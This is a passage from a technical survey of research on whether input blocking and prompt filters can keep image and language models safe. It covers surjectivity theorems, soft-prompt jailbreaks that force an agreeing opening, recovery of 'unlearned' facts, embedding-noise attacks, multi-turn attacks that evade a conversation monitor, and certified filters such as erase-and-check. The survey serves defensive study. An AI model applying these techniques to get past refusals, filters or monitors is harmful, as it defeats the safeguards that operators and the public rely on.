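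Jiang and Haghtalab also state that two-layer networks with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, are almost always surjective if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. This is true when the widths are equal but can fail when the hidden layer is wider. For example, if L(x) equals x for positive x and 0.1x for negative x, the network L(x) + 0.9 L(−x) outputs 9.1 for the input 10 and 8 for the input −10. It never gives a negative output, even if the weights change slightly. A narrower theorem in their appendix adds a condition on the weights that this network violates. The main theorem doesn't depend on either version.

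The position of the normalization also matters. Some transformers normalize after adding the input back, so every output lies on a surface of limited size. Such a block can't produce arbitrary vectors, although Jiang and Haghtalab show that in some cases it can reach almost every point on that surface.

### From initial noise to a finished picture

A deterministic diffusion sampler has the same structure as a residual block. Jiang and Haghtalab write each step as

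x_next = x + δ v(x, t),

where v is the network's prediction of how the picture should change and δ is the length of the step. If v is continuous and bounded, every step is surjective, and so is the whole path from initial noise to picture.

The DDIM rule in *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) also multiplies x by a constant, but the proof still works. At each step, *TINA* tries to solve an equation for the half-finished picture x_t, which also appears on the right-hand side, inside the noise prediction. If that prediction is bounded, the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so an exact solution exists by Brouwer's theorem, even where the search fails to find it.

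Jiang and Haghtalab assume that the prediction is bounded because the denoiser's first layer usually normalizes its input. Stable Diffusion's denoiser begins with a convolution, which is not bounded, but it normalizes just before its last layer, which is enough to bound the prediction. Guidance, which combines a prediction made with text and one made without it, also gives a bounded result.

For Stable Diffusion, the theorem covers the compressed picture, not every array of pixels. The finished picture has 48 times as many numbers as the compressed one, so the decoder can't produce most pixel arrays. But it can produce close copies of most pictures people would recognize, including forbidden ones.

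The proof keeps the text vectors c fixed and works for any c, so the noise-to-image result still holds if the text encoder is changed. This is an inference from the theorem, not one of its stated corollaries. An edited encoder changes which noise produces a given picture, but some noise still produces it. If the system accepts any initial noise, every compressed picture would remain in R even if a block turned every prompt into the same harmless vector.

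That covers SafeText, AdvUnlearn and any other safeguard that acts only on the text. It also covers erasure methods that retrain the denoiser, and even models never trained on the forbidden content. Removing training data can make a picture much harder to obtain from a prompt or a learned word, but it can't remove the picture from W if the attacker can choose any noise.

If a system draws its own Gaussian noise, any prompt has, in principle, a positive probability of leading to a near copy of any given picture. Noise close to the required array gives nearly the same picture, and a Gaussian distribution assigns some probability to every region of space. The probability may be far too small to matter, and a service that derives its noise from a limited list of seeds can't draw every possible array.

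### A news sentence from GPT-2

For language models, the theorem covers transformers that normalize before each branch. For any list of target vectors, there is an equally long list of input vectors that makes the last block return them. The input vectors must be free to take any real values, like those in a soft prompt.

Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They took 20 sentences of up to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training. They also made 25 sequences of up to 50 random words. For each sentence or sequence, they searched for input vectors that would make the model's output, read at every position, match the chosen words.

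Each position in GPT-2 depends only on itself and earlier positions. This simplifies the search, which can find one input vector, keep it, and move on to the next. The search succeeded for all 45 texts and took about 10 seconds per token.

The random sequences are a useful control because there is no reason to expect that GPT-2 learned them in training, yet the search recovered them just as reliably. The attacker also supplies a great deal of input, since the search adjusts at least 768 numbers in each input vector to select one of about 50,000 tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, in copyright disputes, a model's ability to output a protected sentence is poor evidence that the sentence was in its training data if someone has manipulated the model's input vectors.

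The theorem covers the model only up to the last block's output vectors, which GPT-2 normalizes once more before it scores the vocabulary. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that an input can make certain tokens arbitrarily likely by producing a very long vector in the right direction. The final normalization prevents this by limiting the vector's length. A vector in a suitable direction can still make a token the most likely one, which was enough for the GPT-2 experiment.

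If a model picks each token at random according to its probability, blocking inputs can't strictly guarantee safe outputs, even without an attacker. Every token has a probability above zero, so any sentence can follow any prompt unless the operator discards unlikely tokens. Surjectivity matters more when the model always picks the most likely token, because an otherwise unlikely sentence can then appear only if some input makes each of its tokens the most likely.

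### When the model reads its own output

The GPT-2 experiment ran the model once over a complete list of input vectors. In ordinary use, a language model writes one token, adds it to the input and runs again. The attacker controls the prompt but not the tokens the model adds, and Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorem does not directly apply to this process.

Their appendix proves a negative result for a simplified form of this loop, in which the model's output vector goes straight back in as the next input. Every block adds a correction of limited size, so the whole network can move a vector by no more than some distance C. If the first output is b₁, the second run starts from b₁ at the new position, and its output b₂ must satisfy

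‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C.

The model therefore can't return the zero vector followed by a vector longer than C, whatever the prompt vectors. This is true for any finite weights. A single run is surjective because the correction is limited and the attacker can choose the starting point freely. The same limit makes two runs in a row non-surjective, because the first run fixes the starting point of the second.

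Unlike this loop, real language models turn b₁ into a token and look up that token's embedding. The embedding table is finite, so the vectors at later positions stay within a limited distance of its entries (plus any position vector), and the model cannot reach most vectors.

None of this rules out particular sentences. The excluded pairs of vectors lie far apart, whereas the choice of a token depends mostly on a vector's direction. Jiang and Haghtalab note more generally that a non-surjective network may still produce every harmful output, since the outputs it can't produce may all be harmless.

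The prompt also consists of tokens, so, as with an image model's text encoder, almost no vector is the exact result of any prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) call the vectors that no prompt produces exactly "holes" and prove that adding a typical steering vector to a model's internal state almost surely produces one. Here too, a prompt may still come close enough to have the same effect.

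*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar-sounding but different theorem, that two different prompts almost surely give different internal states. "Invertible" in the title means that someone who has the internal states can work out the prompt that produced them, not that every possible state comes from some prompt.

The positive theorem fits robot controllers more closely, because they receive new sensor readings at every step. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a common type of controller can produce almost any sequence of actions from some sequence of inputs, and they suggest that such an input could be a video clip shown to the robot. But the theorem assumes the attacker can choose any vectors, while real sensors return only limited readings. In addition, their example controller takes measurements of the robot's body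 as input, not video.

### Existence and search

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Applying F repeatedly works in both the earlier DDIM example and the tanh example. But for g(x) = x + 3 tanh(x) and the target 1, starting from 0, it eventually alternates forever between about 3.9 and −2.0, although the answer is near 0.25. In one dimension, repeatedly halving an interval around the answer would find it quickly, but no comparably simple method is known for thousands of dimensions.

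*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that the general problem, finding even an approximate Brouwer fixed point in many dimensions, is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

Such results describe the worst case, so they offer little protection. An attacker only needs some unsafe output to be easy to find, and attacks on GPT-2 succeeded in all 45 trials. The denoiser also contributes fairly little at each DDIM step, which helps simple methods converge.

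The attacker must also know the target, at least approximately, which limits the harm as it does for *TINA*. For example, an attacker cannot use the theorem to extract a secret they don't already know. Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk greater for robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm but need the robot to carry it out. They also note that a language model might supply the harmful details itself once an attacker has forced it to begin an answer. The theorem covers at most the start of that process, because the rest depends on the model reading its own output.

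Surjectivity does not indicate how capable a model is. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective, and so is a program that displays any picture a user gives it. The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, which fits the earlier finding that an untrained network could reproduce a celebrity's face from suitable noise. Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training is not a sufficient defense. That conclusion is sound for an attacker who can write any vector, but the theorem is not evidence that training fails against ordinary prompts.

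The paper contrasts safety training with filters that check the finished output. A generator followed by a filter is not surjective, because it never returns an output the filter rejects. The filter can still miss unsafe outputs, and an attacker who runs the generator on their own machine can omit the filter.

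## Soft prompts on language models and the limits of what a prompt can reach

Jiang and Haghtalab had to know every word of a news sentence in advance to make GPT-2 reproduce it. Most attackers want text they couldn't write themselves, so the model has to supply the content. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used a soft prompt to force only the first few words of an answer and let the model write the rest. Their paper, *Soft Prompt Threats*, was the first systematic study of such attacks on open language models trained to refuse harmful requests or to forget particular facts.

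### Forcing the first words of an answer

The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't change them. Write E(p) for the embeddings of a harmful request p, v for a soft prompt that follows them, and y for an opening that agrees to help. The search looks for

v* = the v that minimizes −log P(y | E(p), v),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to y. Nothing limits the length or direction of the vectors in v. A model that has begun by agreeing usually continues in the same vein.

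Schwinn and colleagues attacked four models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. When they fitted a separate soft prompt to each request, they got past the refusal almost every time. The lowest success rate was 99.4%, for Vicuna with a soft prompt of one vector.

The test was lenient. An answer counted as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases, and an attack needed only one success at any point during the search. For Llama 2, the success rate was as low as 68.5% when only the first answer with the forced opening counted. A separate classifier rated the attacked answers significantly more toxic than ordinary ones for three of the four models, which suggests that the attack changed more than the opening. But the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, so fluent but useless instructions would have counted as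 successes.

The attack also took little computation, producing the forced opening after nine search steps on average, about ten thousand times faster than comparable searches over text. The researchers then fitted a single soft prompt to a quarter of the requests and tried it on the rest. On Llama 2, it worked for 93.6% of those remaining requests, compared with 88.8% when they instead retrained the model's weights to remove its refusals.

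### Facts that a model had supposedly forgotten

Developers sometimes retrain a language model to remove particular facts, much as they erase concepts from image models. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it 55 questions about the books and made sure the forced openings didn't contain the answers.

| Model | Method | Questions answered correctly |
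|---|---|---|
| Original | One ordinary answer | 34.5% |
| Trained to forget | One ordinary answer | 3.6% |
| Trained to forget | 100 random answers | 27.8% |
| Trained to forget | Soft prompt | 30.9% |
| Trained to forget | Soft prompt and random answers | 38.2% |

The figures for random answers and soft prompts count a question as answered if any attempt was right, whereas the ordinary answers had one attempt. The 38.2% therefore doesn't show that the retrained model knew more than the original. Random answers without a soft prompt recovered nearly as much as the attack did, so most of the recovered facts could be obtained just by asking a hundred times. Some answers may also be guessable in a hundred tries, and a model that had never encountered the books would be a useful control.

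The 30.9% includes answers that the researchers read from the model's intermediate layers. With the final layer alone, the figure was 25.5%. Longer soft prompts did worse. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since a larger search can fit the forced opening too closely and make the text that follows worse.

A second test used invented facts, which Llama 2 could have learned only from the researchers' training. The researchers trained the model on these facts and then trained it to forget 1% of them. Its answers about the forgotten facts scored 0.26 to 0.28 for word overlap with the correct answers, and soft prompts raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.54. The forced opening was the same for every question.

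In both tests, the search never had access to the correct answers, so apart from lucky guesses, the recovered facts must have come from the model's weights. The attacks on image models, by contrast, start from pictures of the forbidden content and may introduce some of it themselves.

### Defenses trained on altered embeddings

Later defenses try to make a model refuse even when an attacker alters the prompt's embeddings. They use adversarial training, as AdvUnlearn does for image models, and search for changes to the embeddings that make a harmful answer more likely. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2024 and explains that searching embeddings is far more efficient than searching text. A related method alters the model's internal states instead.

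This kind of training usually keeps each change within a fixed radius of a real prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified transformer to study why such training also helps against text attacks, and it also assumes a limited radius. Someone who writes a soft prompt can search outside that radius, far from anything the training covered.

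*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" of defense it compares. The researchers could detect differences between the defenses only by restricting the attacker to changing some of the numbers in each embedding, for example 112 of 3,584 in the model Gemma 2 9B.

Training on embeddings may still help against attackers who can only write text, but the evidence is mixed. Two papers from 2026 tested it against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions that the model then follows. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) adds annotations that mark parts of the input as data. A text search guided by the model's gradients broke the original version. Training on a stored collection of such attacks lowered their success rate to 28% at best, but the rate then rose again because the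 model had learned to block only the old attacks. The researchers then trained against a fresh embedding attack at every step, as the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 had suggested. Afterward the text search failed on most items, and the model became slightly less useful.

*SecPO* (2026) found no such benefit. With six versions of embedding-based training on Llama 3.1, injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training on fixed text examples.

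Another group of defenses tries to stop people from retraining open models for harmful purposes, and assumes that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behavior. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried to elicit it instead. One method was to write the beginning of the model's answer, which has much the same aim as the soft prompt above but uses ordinary text. Another was to remove the internal direction the model uses to refuse. Such attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

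### The reachable outputs of a text prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked instead which outputs a prompt can't produce. They borrowed their definitions from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a machine.

In their setup, part of the input is a fixed sequence of tokens x₀, such as a passage from a document. The attacker places a control prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The model then writes a continuation by choosing the most likely token each time. The reachable output set is

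R_k(x₀) = { y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model continue "u, then x₀" with y }.

This set contains only a tiny share of all possible texts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, k control tokens allow about V^k prompts, each leading to one continuation, but there are V^r texts of r tokens. Ten control tokens can therefore reach at most about one in V of all 11-token texts, or one in 65,536 for Falcon-7b, one of the models in the study. This doesn't help a developer much, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish and the count doesn't identify which texts are out of reach.

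### A bound for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a bound that does identify unreachable outputs, but only for a single attention layer. The layer receives k control vectors and m fixed vectors. At each position, it averages the vectors' values with weights proportional to the exponentiated scores, as in cross-attention.

Take position i among the fixed vectors. Let g_i be the sum of its exponentiated scores for the fixed vectors, and let s be the same sum for the control vectors. The layer's output there is

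y_i = [g_i / (g_i + s)] a_i + [s / (g_i + s)] b,

where a_i is the output that the fixed vectors would give by themselves and b is a weighted average of the control vectors' values. The control vectors can thus dilute a_i and add b to it, but they can't do anything else.

Suppose the attacker wants a particular target vector at this position. Part of a_i points along the target and the rest, a_i^⊥, is perpendicular to it. To hit the target, the control vectors have to cancel the perpendicular part, which is possible only if

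g_i ‖a_i^⊥‖ ≤ s ‖b‖.

The right-hand side has an upper limit. Let M_u be the greatest length allowed for a control vector and M_x the length of the longest fixed vector. Let σ_q, σ_k and σ_v be the largest factors by which the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector (their largest singular values), and let d_k be the number of coordinates in a key. Then b is no longer than σ_v M_u, and no score exceeds

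α = σ_q σ_k M_u M_x / √d_k.

It follows that s is at most k e^α. The theorem says that the target is unreachable if, at any position i,

‖a_i^⊥‖ > k e^α σ_v M_u / g_i.

The right-hand side is proportional to k, so doubling the number of control vectors doubles the discrepancy they might correct. The right-hand side grows much faster with M_u, which also appears in the exponent.

For example, suppose that M_x, d_k and the three stretching factors all equal 1, that the perpendicular part has length 0.5, and that there are 100 fixed vectors with scores of 0, so g_i = 100. If M_u = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.027k, and the theorem rules out the target for up to 18 control vectors. If M_u = 2, it rules out the target for only up to three. If M_u = 3, it doesn't rule out the target even for one. A target that the theorem doesn't rule out may still be unreachable.

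Someone who can write soft-prompt vectors of any length can make M_u arbitrarily large, and the bound then excludes nothing. Most transformers limit vector length by normalizing before attention, but the limit is very high. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers, so their normalized length is about 28. With keys of 64 numbers, and ignoring the trained scale factors, α is then about 96 even if the matrices don't stretch anything. e^96 is about 5 × 10^41, so unless g_i is similarly extreme, the bound excludes almost nothing here either.

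The theorem also does not cover the rest of the model, which adds the layer's output to its input and repeats the process many times. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem covers whole transformers, but it assumes the attacker sets every input vector, whereas a soft prompt leaves x₀ in place.

### Making unlikely tokens likely

Bhargava and colleagues tested how much of the reachable set they could find in practice. They took short Wikipedia excerpts as x₀, chose a single target token for each, and searched for a control prompt of up to ten real tokens that made the target the most likely next token.

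When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models tested. For the 75 tokens that a model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. In the hardest test, which drew targets evenly from the whole range of most to least likely tokens, the search still succeeded for 46.43% of targets on Falcon-7b.

Among the targets the search reached, a token's original likelihood made little difference to the length of the prompt needed. Four or fewer control tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. An output's low probability is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce it.

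The paper calls the remaining targets unreachable, but the search only failed to find prompts for them. A better search or a longer prompt might succeed. Each experiment also forced only one token, far less than a paragraph, although the attack on Llama 2 and the other open models suggests that an attacker may need to force only the first few words.

### One prompt for many inputs

Lester and colleagues gave their soft prompts a harder task, because each prompt had to work for many inputs. Theorists have since studied which functions a transformer can compute when only the prompt changes. In some of their results it can approximate almost any function, and in others it can't fit two examples, largely because the results rest on different assumptions about the weights and the inputs.

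Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, for any required accuracy and any limit on how steep the functions may be, there is one transformer that can approximate every function within that limit, given the right prompt for each.

Wang and colleagues choose their transformer's weights instead of training them. They round inputs and outputs to points on a grid, list every possible function on that grid, and build a transformer that uses the prompt to select a function from the list. If the input and output are single numbers rounded to one of ten values, the list has 10^10 functions. If they are pairs of such numbers, it has 100^100. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such weights. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that a later construction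 would need a prompt size of more than 10^(10^640) to store two examples.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, do without special weights. Their transformer has one attention layer and random weights that nobody has trained. Given n examples of a function, with inputs x_i and outputs y_i, they construct one prompt vector for each example. The attention layer then returns approximately

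f̂(x) = Σ y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²),

where x is the new input and h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. This is an average of the known outputs in which nearby examples count most. Attention already averages values with exponential weights, so it is enough to choose prompt vectors whose scores match the exponents. With random Gaussian weights, suitable prompt vectors exist with probability one.

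The number of prompt vectors needed depends heavily on the dimension D of the inputs. For the smoothest functions the theorem covers, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors if D = 1 and a million times as many if D = 10.

The prompt in this construction contains the whole function, and the random network only reads it out. Similarly, the untrained image network reproduced Taylor Swift's face when given suitable noise. The construction implies that attackers can get out of a model what they put into the prompt, but not that they can get anything they don't already have.

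Wang and colleagues also proved that, for one-layer transformers that meet certain conditions, there are pairs of examples that no prompt of any length can fit. The formula for y_i above helps explain why. If two inputs end in the same token, the prompt contributes the same vector b at that position in both cases, though possibly in different amounts, so it can't push the two answers in unrelated directions. Hsu and Lai avoid this limit because their input is a single token, and changing that token changes its scores for every prompt vector.

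Meyer and colleagues proved limits for transformers with any weights and any number of layers, as long as the input vectors have limited length. Suppose a prompt of p vectors has to give the right answers to k inputs, each m vectors long, to within an error of ε. Let r be the greatest length of a vector, d its number of coordinates, and L the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. Prompts that are close together lead to nearly the same answers, so at most about (3Lr/ε)^(dp) prompts need to be counted separately. There are at least about (r/3ε)^(dmk) clearly different lists of answers. When the lists far outnumber the prompts, no prompt can produce most of them.

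For example, with r = 30, ε = 1 and L = 1,000, each prompt vector can account for at most about five answer vectors, so the number of examples a prompt can store grows no faster than its length. Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to prompts of any length, but it is too high to matter in practice. For vectors of 768 numbers, their formula gives a threshold of roughly 10^231 inputs or more, even with L and r both set to 1. Like the count of text prompts, these bounds don't identify which answers are unreachable.

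### A task that no tuned prompt solved

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe a task on which tuned prompts fell short. They trained small networks to predict flips of a coin whose bias was chosen at random for each sequence. Such a network learns to estimate the bias from the flips so far. After h heads and t tails, the best estimate of the probability of another head is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

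They then tuned prompts for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal, while the best prompt of six actual flips did not.

The next task was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the second one, so the correct probability of another head is almost exactly 80%. The trained network's formula gives 11/12, or about 92%, and approaches 100% as the heads continue. Adding flips to the prompt shifts the estimate but can't make it level off at 80%.

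Soft prompts might have been able to do what actual flips can't, since their vectors don't correspond to any flips. They improved the predictions, but none of the searches reached the optimum with either six or 25 vectors, while retraining all the weights did. This experimental result doesn't prove that no soft prompt could reach the optimum. Surprisingly, soft prompts on an untrained transformer came fairly close to the optimum on the same mixture, although the predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than those used for tuning.

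These limits give a developer little protection because they all apply to one prompt that has to work for many inputs. An attacker can fit a new soft prompt to each request and needs only one suitable output for that request.

### Small changes to an existing prompt

A soft prompt adds new vectors that can lie anywhere in the embedding space. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) slightly changes the embeddings of an existing prompt as a safeguard, without adding any vectors. The method makes several copies of the prompt's embeddings, adds random noise to each, and generates an answer from each copy. A moderation service scores the answers for harm, and the method moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score.

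Of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the number that led to flagged answers fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 and from 278 to 59 for a small version of Gemma 3. Saglam and Kalogerias measured success with the same moderation service that guides the method, so the zero is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The method also relies on checking outputs, which an input block doesn't do.

Each altered embedding remained closer to its original token than to any other, so translating the vectors back into text would have produced the original prompt. A filter that checks only the text would miss a harmful change of the same size.

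Saglam and Kalogerias also tried running the method in reverse, to make answers more harmful. They report informally, without figures, that this didn't produce meaningfully harmful text. They say this is partly because a safety-trained model's answers already score close to zero, so the differences between the noisy copies are mostly random and give the search no direction. They also suggest that safety training creates a broad region around a prompt in which the model keeps refusing.

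The lack of direction plausibly explains the result, but it is a weakness of this search rather than a strength of the model. A harm score stays flat while the model refuses. Schwinn and colleagues instead use the probability that the response opens by agreeing, which can rise from one in a billion to one in a million while the model still refuses, giving a search something to follow.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the suggestion of a broad refusing region. In the tests in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, successful attacks left the embeddings with almost the same length and direction as before. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and Sirri (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of harmful requests, without a directed search. Every open model they tested eventually gave an unsafe answer to every request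 in a standard collection. The first success typically came within a minute. Saglam and Kalogerias's own comparisons show a hint of the same effect. On a set of 400 harmful requests, an existing defense that adds random noise to the embeddings and combines the resulting answers increased the number of flagged answers from 17 to 25.

The size of the changes may account for much of the disagreement. A small enough change can't alter the answer. Suppose the model's top-scoring token leads the next one by a margin q, and a change of size δ in the embeddings moves any token's score by at most Lδ. The top token then stays on top whenever δ is below q/(2L). A developer who knew L could use this to certify a small region around one prompt, at least for one token. A soft prompt starts from no particular text and can lie anywhere, so such a certificate gives no guarantee for it.

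Many changes are too large for such a certificate to cover but still small compared with the distances between tokens. A vocabulary of around 100,000 entries is sparse in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, so there is a lot of room around each entry. Saglam and Kalogerias use changes in this range to make answers safer, but harmful changes can also fall within it.

### Image inputs

If a hosted language model accepts images as well as text, users have another way to influence its internal vectors. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text vectors. An attacker can adjust the pixels in small steps, as with reference images for an image generator.

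Schwinn and colleagues cite early evidence that this matters. In 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found that models taking both text and images were hard to attack through the text but vulnerable through the images.

An image gives an attacker less freedom than a soft prompt, because pixel values have fixed limits and the image can produce only vectors that the encoder returns. Attackers also usually don't have a hosted model's weights, so they would have to prepare the image on an open model and hope it works on the hosted one, or adjust it based on the hosted model's answers. But even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers to adjust.

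## Prompt filters: a certificate and an impossibility theorem

Blocking inputs is most likely to work when a hosted language model accepts only text and the operator filters every prompt. In this setting, one theorem certifies that a filter will still catch certain harmful prompts after an attacker adds text to them, and another proves that for some models no fast filter can work.

### Erasing tokens before checking

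Many early attacks on language models added a string of seemingly meaningless tokens, found by automated search, to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The same kind of search can also defeat filters. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained a small filter that caught all 120 harmful prompts in a test set. When the search added 12 tokens to each prompt, the filter missed all of them.

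The remedy, erase-and-check, applies the filter to the whole prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens, which takes d + 1 checks. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system refuses the prompt.

The proof is short. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends a suffix s of at most d tokens. At some point the procedure erases exactly as many tokens as s contains, which leaves P. The filter flags P, so the system refuses the longer prompt too. Write h(P) for the probability that the filter flags P, and H(P + s) for the probability that erase-and-check refuses P with the suffix. Then

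average of H(P + s) ≥ average of h(P), for every s of at most d tokens,

where both averages run over the same collection of harmful prompts.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover them all. The certificate also requires no simulated attacks. A developer measures how often the filter catches unaltered harmful prompts, and that rate is a lower bound on how often it catches them with any suffix within the limit added, including suffixes from search methods that don't exist yet.

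Kumar and colleagues obtained a certified rate of 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with a small filter they trained. The second test was small, and they had used the other 400 prompts from the same collection to train and validate the filter. A filter that misses 2% of such prompts would still have about a 9% chance of catching all 120. Llama 2's answers also vary randomly, and the certificate applies to each attempt separately, so someone who resubmits a prompt gets another chance to get past the filter.

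### The cost for harmless prompts

Each extra check can raise a false alarm. If every check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless text, and the errors were independent, 21 checks would wrongly refuse about 2% of harmless prompts. In experiments that erased up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check accepted about 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small filter. Kumar and colleagues had trained the small filter on shortened versions of harmless prompts to keep its acceptance rate high. The test prompts were also easy, on topics such as Marie Curie and solar energy, so the acceptance rate could be lower for requests about medicine or security.

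The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens anywhere. The table gives the count for a 40-token prompt in which up to 20 tokens may come from the attacker.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 619 billion |

For scattered tokens, the small filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt when it erased up to two tokens and 28 seconds when it erased up to six. Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts that check only some of the versions. Checking a random 30% caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, but this loses the certificate, because the version with exactly the adversarial tokens erased may not be in the sample.

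Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes than randomized smoothing, an older technique that follows the majority of the checks. With d = 20, a majority vote can't certify suffixes of more than 10 tokens. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version because it protects only against attacks that make harmful prompts look harmless. Attackers have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful.

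### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the filter's decision. It guarantees that the filter will refuse a prompt it already recognizes as harmful, even with up to d added tokens, so those altered versions never reach the generator. It doesn't guarantee that the prompts that do reach the generator lead to safe outputs, and bounding the probability of an unsafe output would take a different kind of certificate. It also doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses or recognized prompts with more than d added tokens.

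An attacker can also rewrite the request instead of adding to it, and then erasing parts of the prompt can't recover one that the filter recognizes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this with 100 fluent, publicly circulating prompts on six open models. The attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average without a defense and 13.16% of the time with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

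The success rate fell from 56% to 43% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 0% to 11% on a DeepSeek model. Erase-and-check can only refuse a prompt or pass it on, so it can't make a model more compliant. The increase must have another cause, such as random variation between runs, so the averages are only a rough measure. They are still consistent with the theorem, which gives no guarantee for prompts of this kind.

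The certificate for SmoothLLM, another defense, depends instead on how often random character changes disable an attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's answers. If the changes have an 80% chance of disabling an attack in each copy, at least five of ten copies will be safe 99.4% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, that happens 0.2% of the time. Changing a few characters rarely alters the meaning of a fluent request, and the average attack success rate with SmoothLLM was 15.17%, slightly higher than with no defense.

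Checking more of the conversation didn't solve the problem either. Pratap and colleagues tested attacks spread over four messages against a monitor that reread the whole conversation after each message. The attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time, and the monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of the successful ones.

### Time-lock puzzles

These failures leave open whether a better filter could catch every harmful prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, for some models no filter can catch every harmful prompt while running much faster than the model.

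The assumption concerns time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in 1996. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The last remainder unlocks the message. Each squaring uses the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't speed up the work.

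The puzzle's maker has a shortcut, because they chose n as the product of two primes p and q. They can divide 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and use the remainder as the exponent. Suppose p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 at each step, and gets 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 2 · 10 = 20, which leaves 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. In a real puzzle the primes are far too large for the solver to find, and t can be in the billions.

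Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, although decades of experience support the assumption. A large quantum computer could find the primes. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but the main theorem's proof covers only the 1996 design.

### A model that defeats every fast filter

The theorem requires the filter to have less computing power than the model, which is normal in practice. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that the filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) adds that filters have to decide quickly and can't follow long chains of reasoning.

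The theorem applies when the model has time for about t steps and the filter has time for far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a fixed but unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion, the filter would have well under a million steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always has a tenth of the model's computing power, because t/10 exceeds t^ε once t is large enough.

Leaving out technical conditions, the theorem states:

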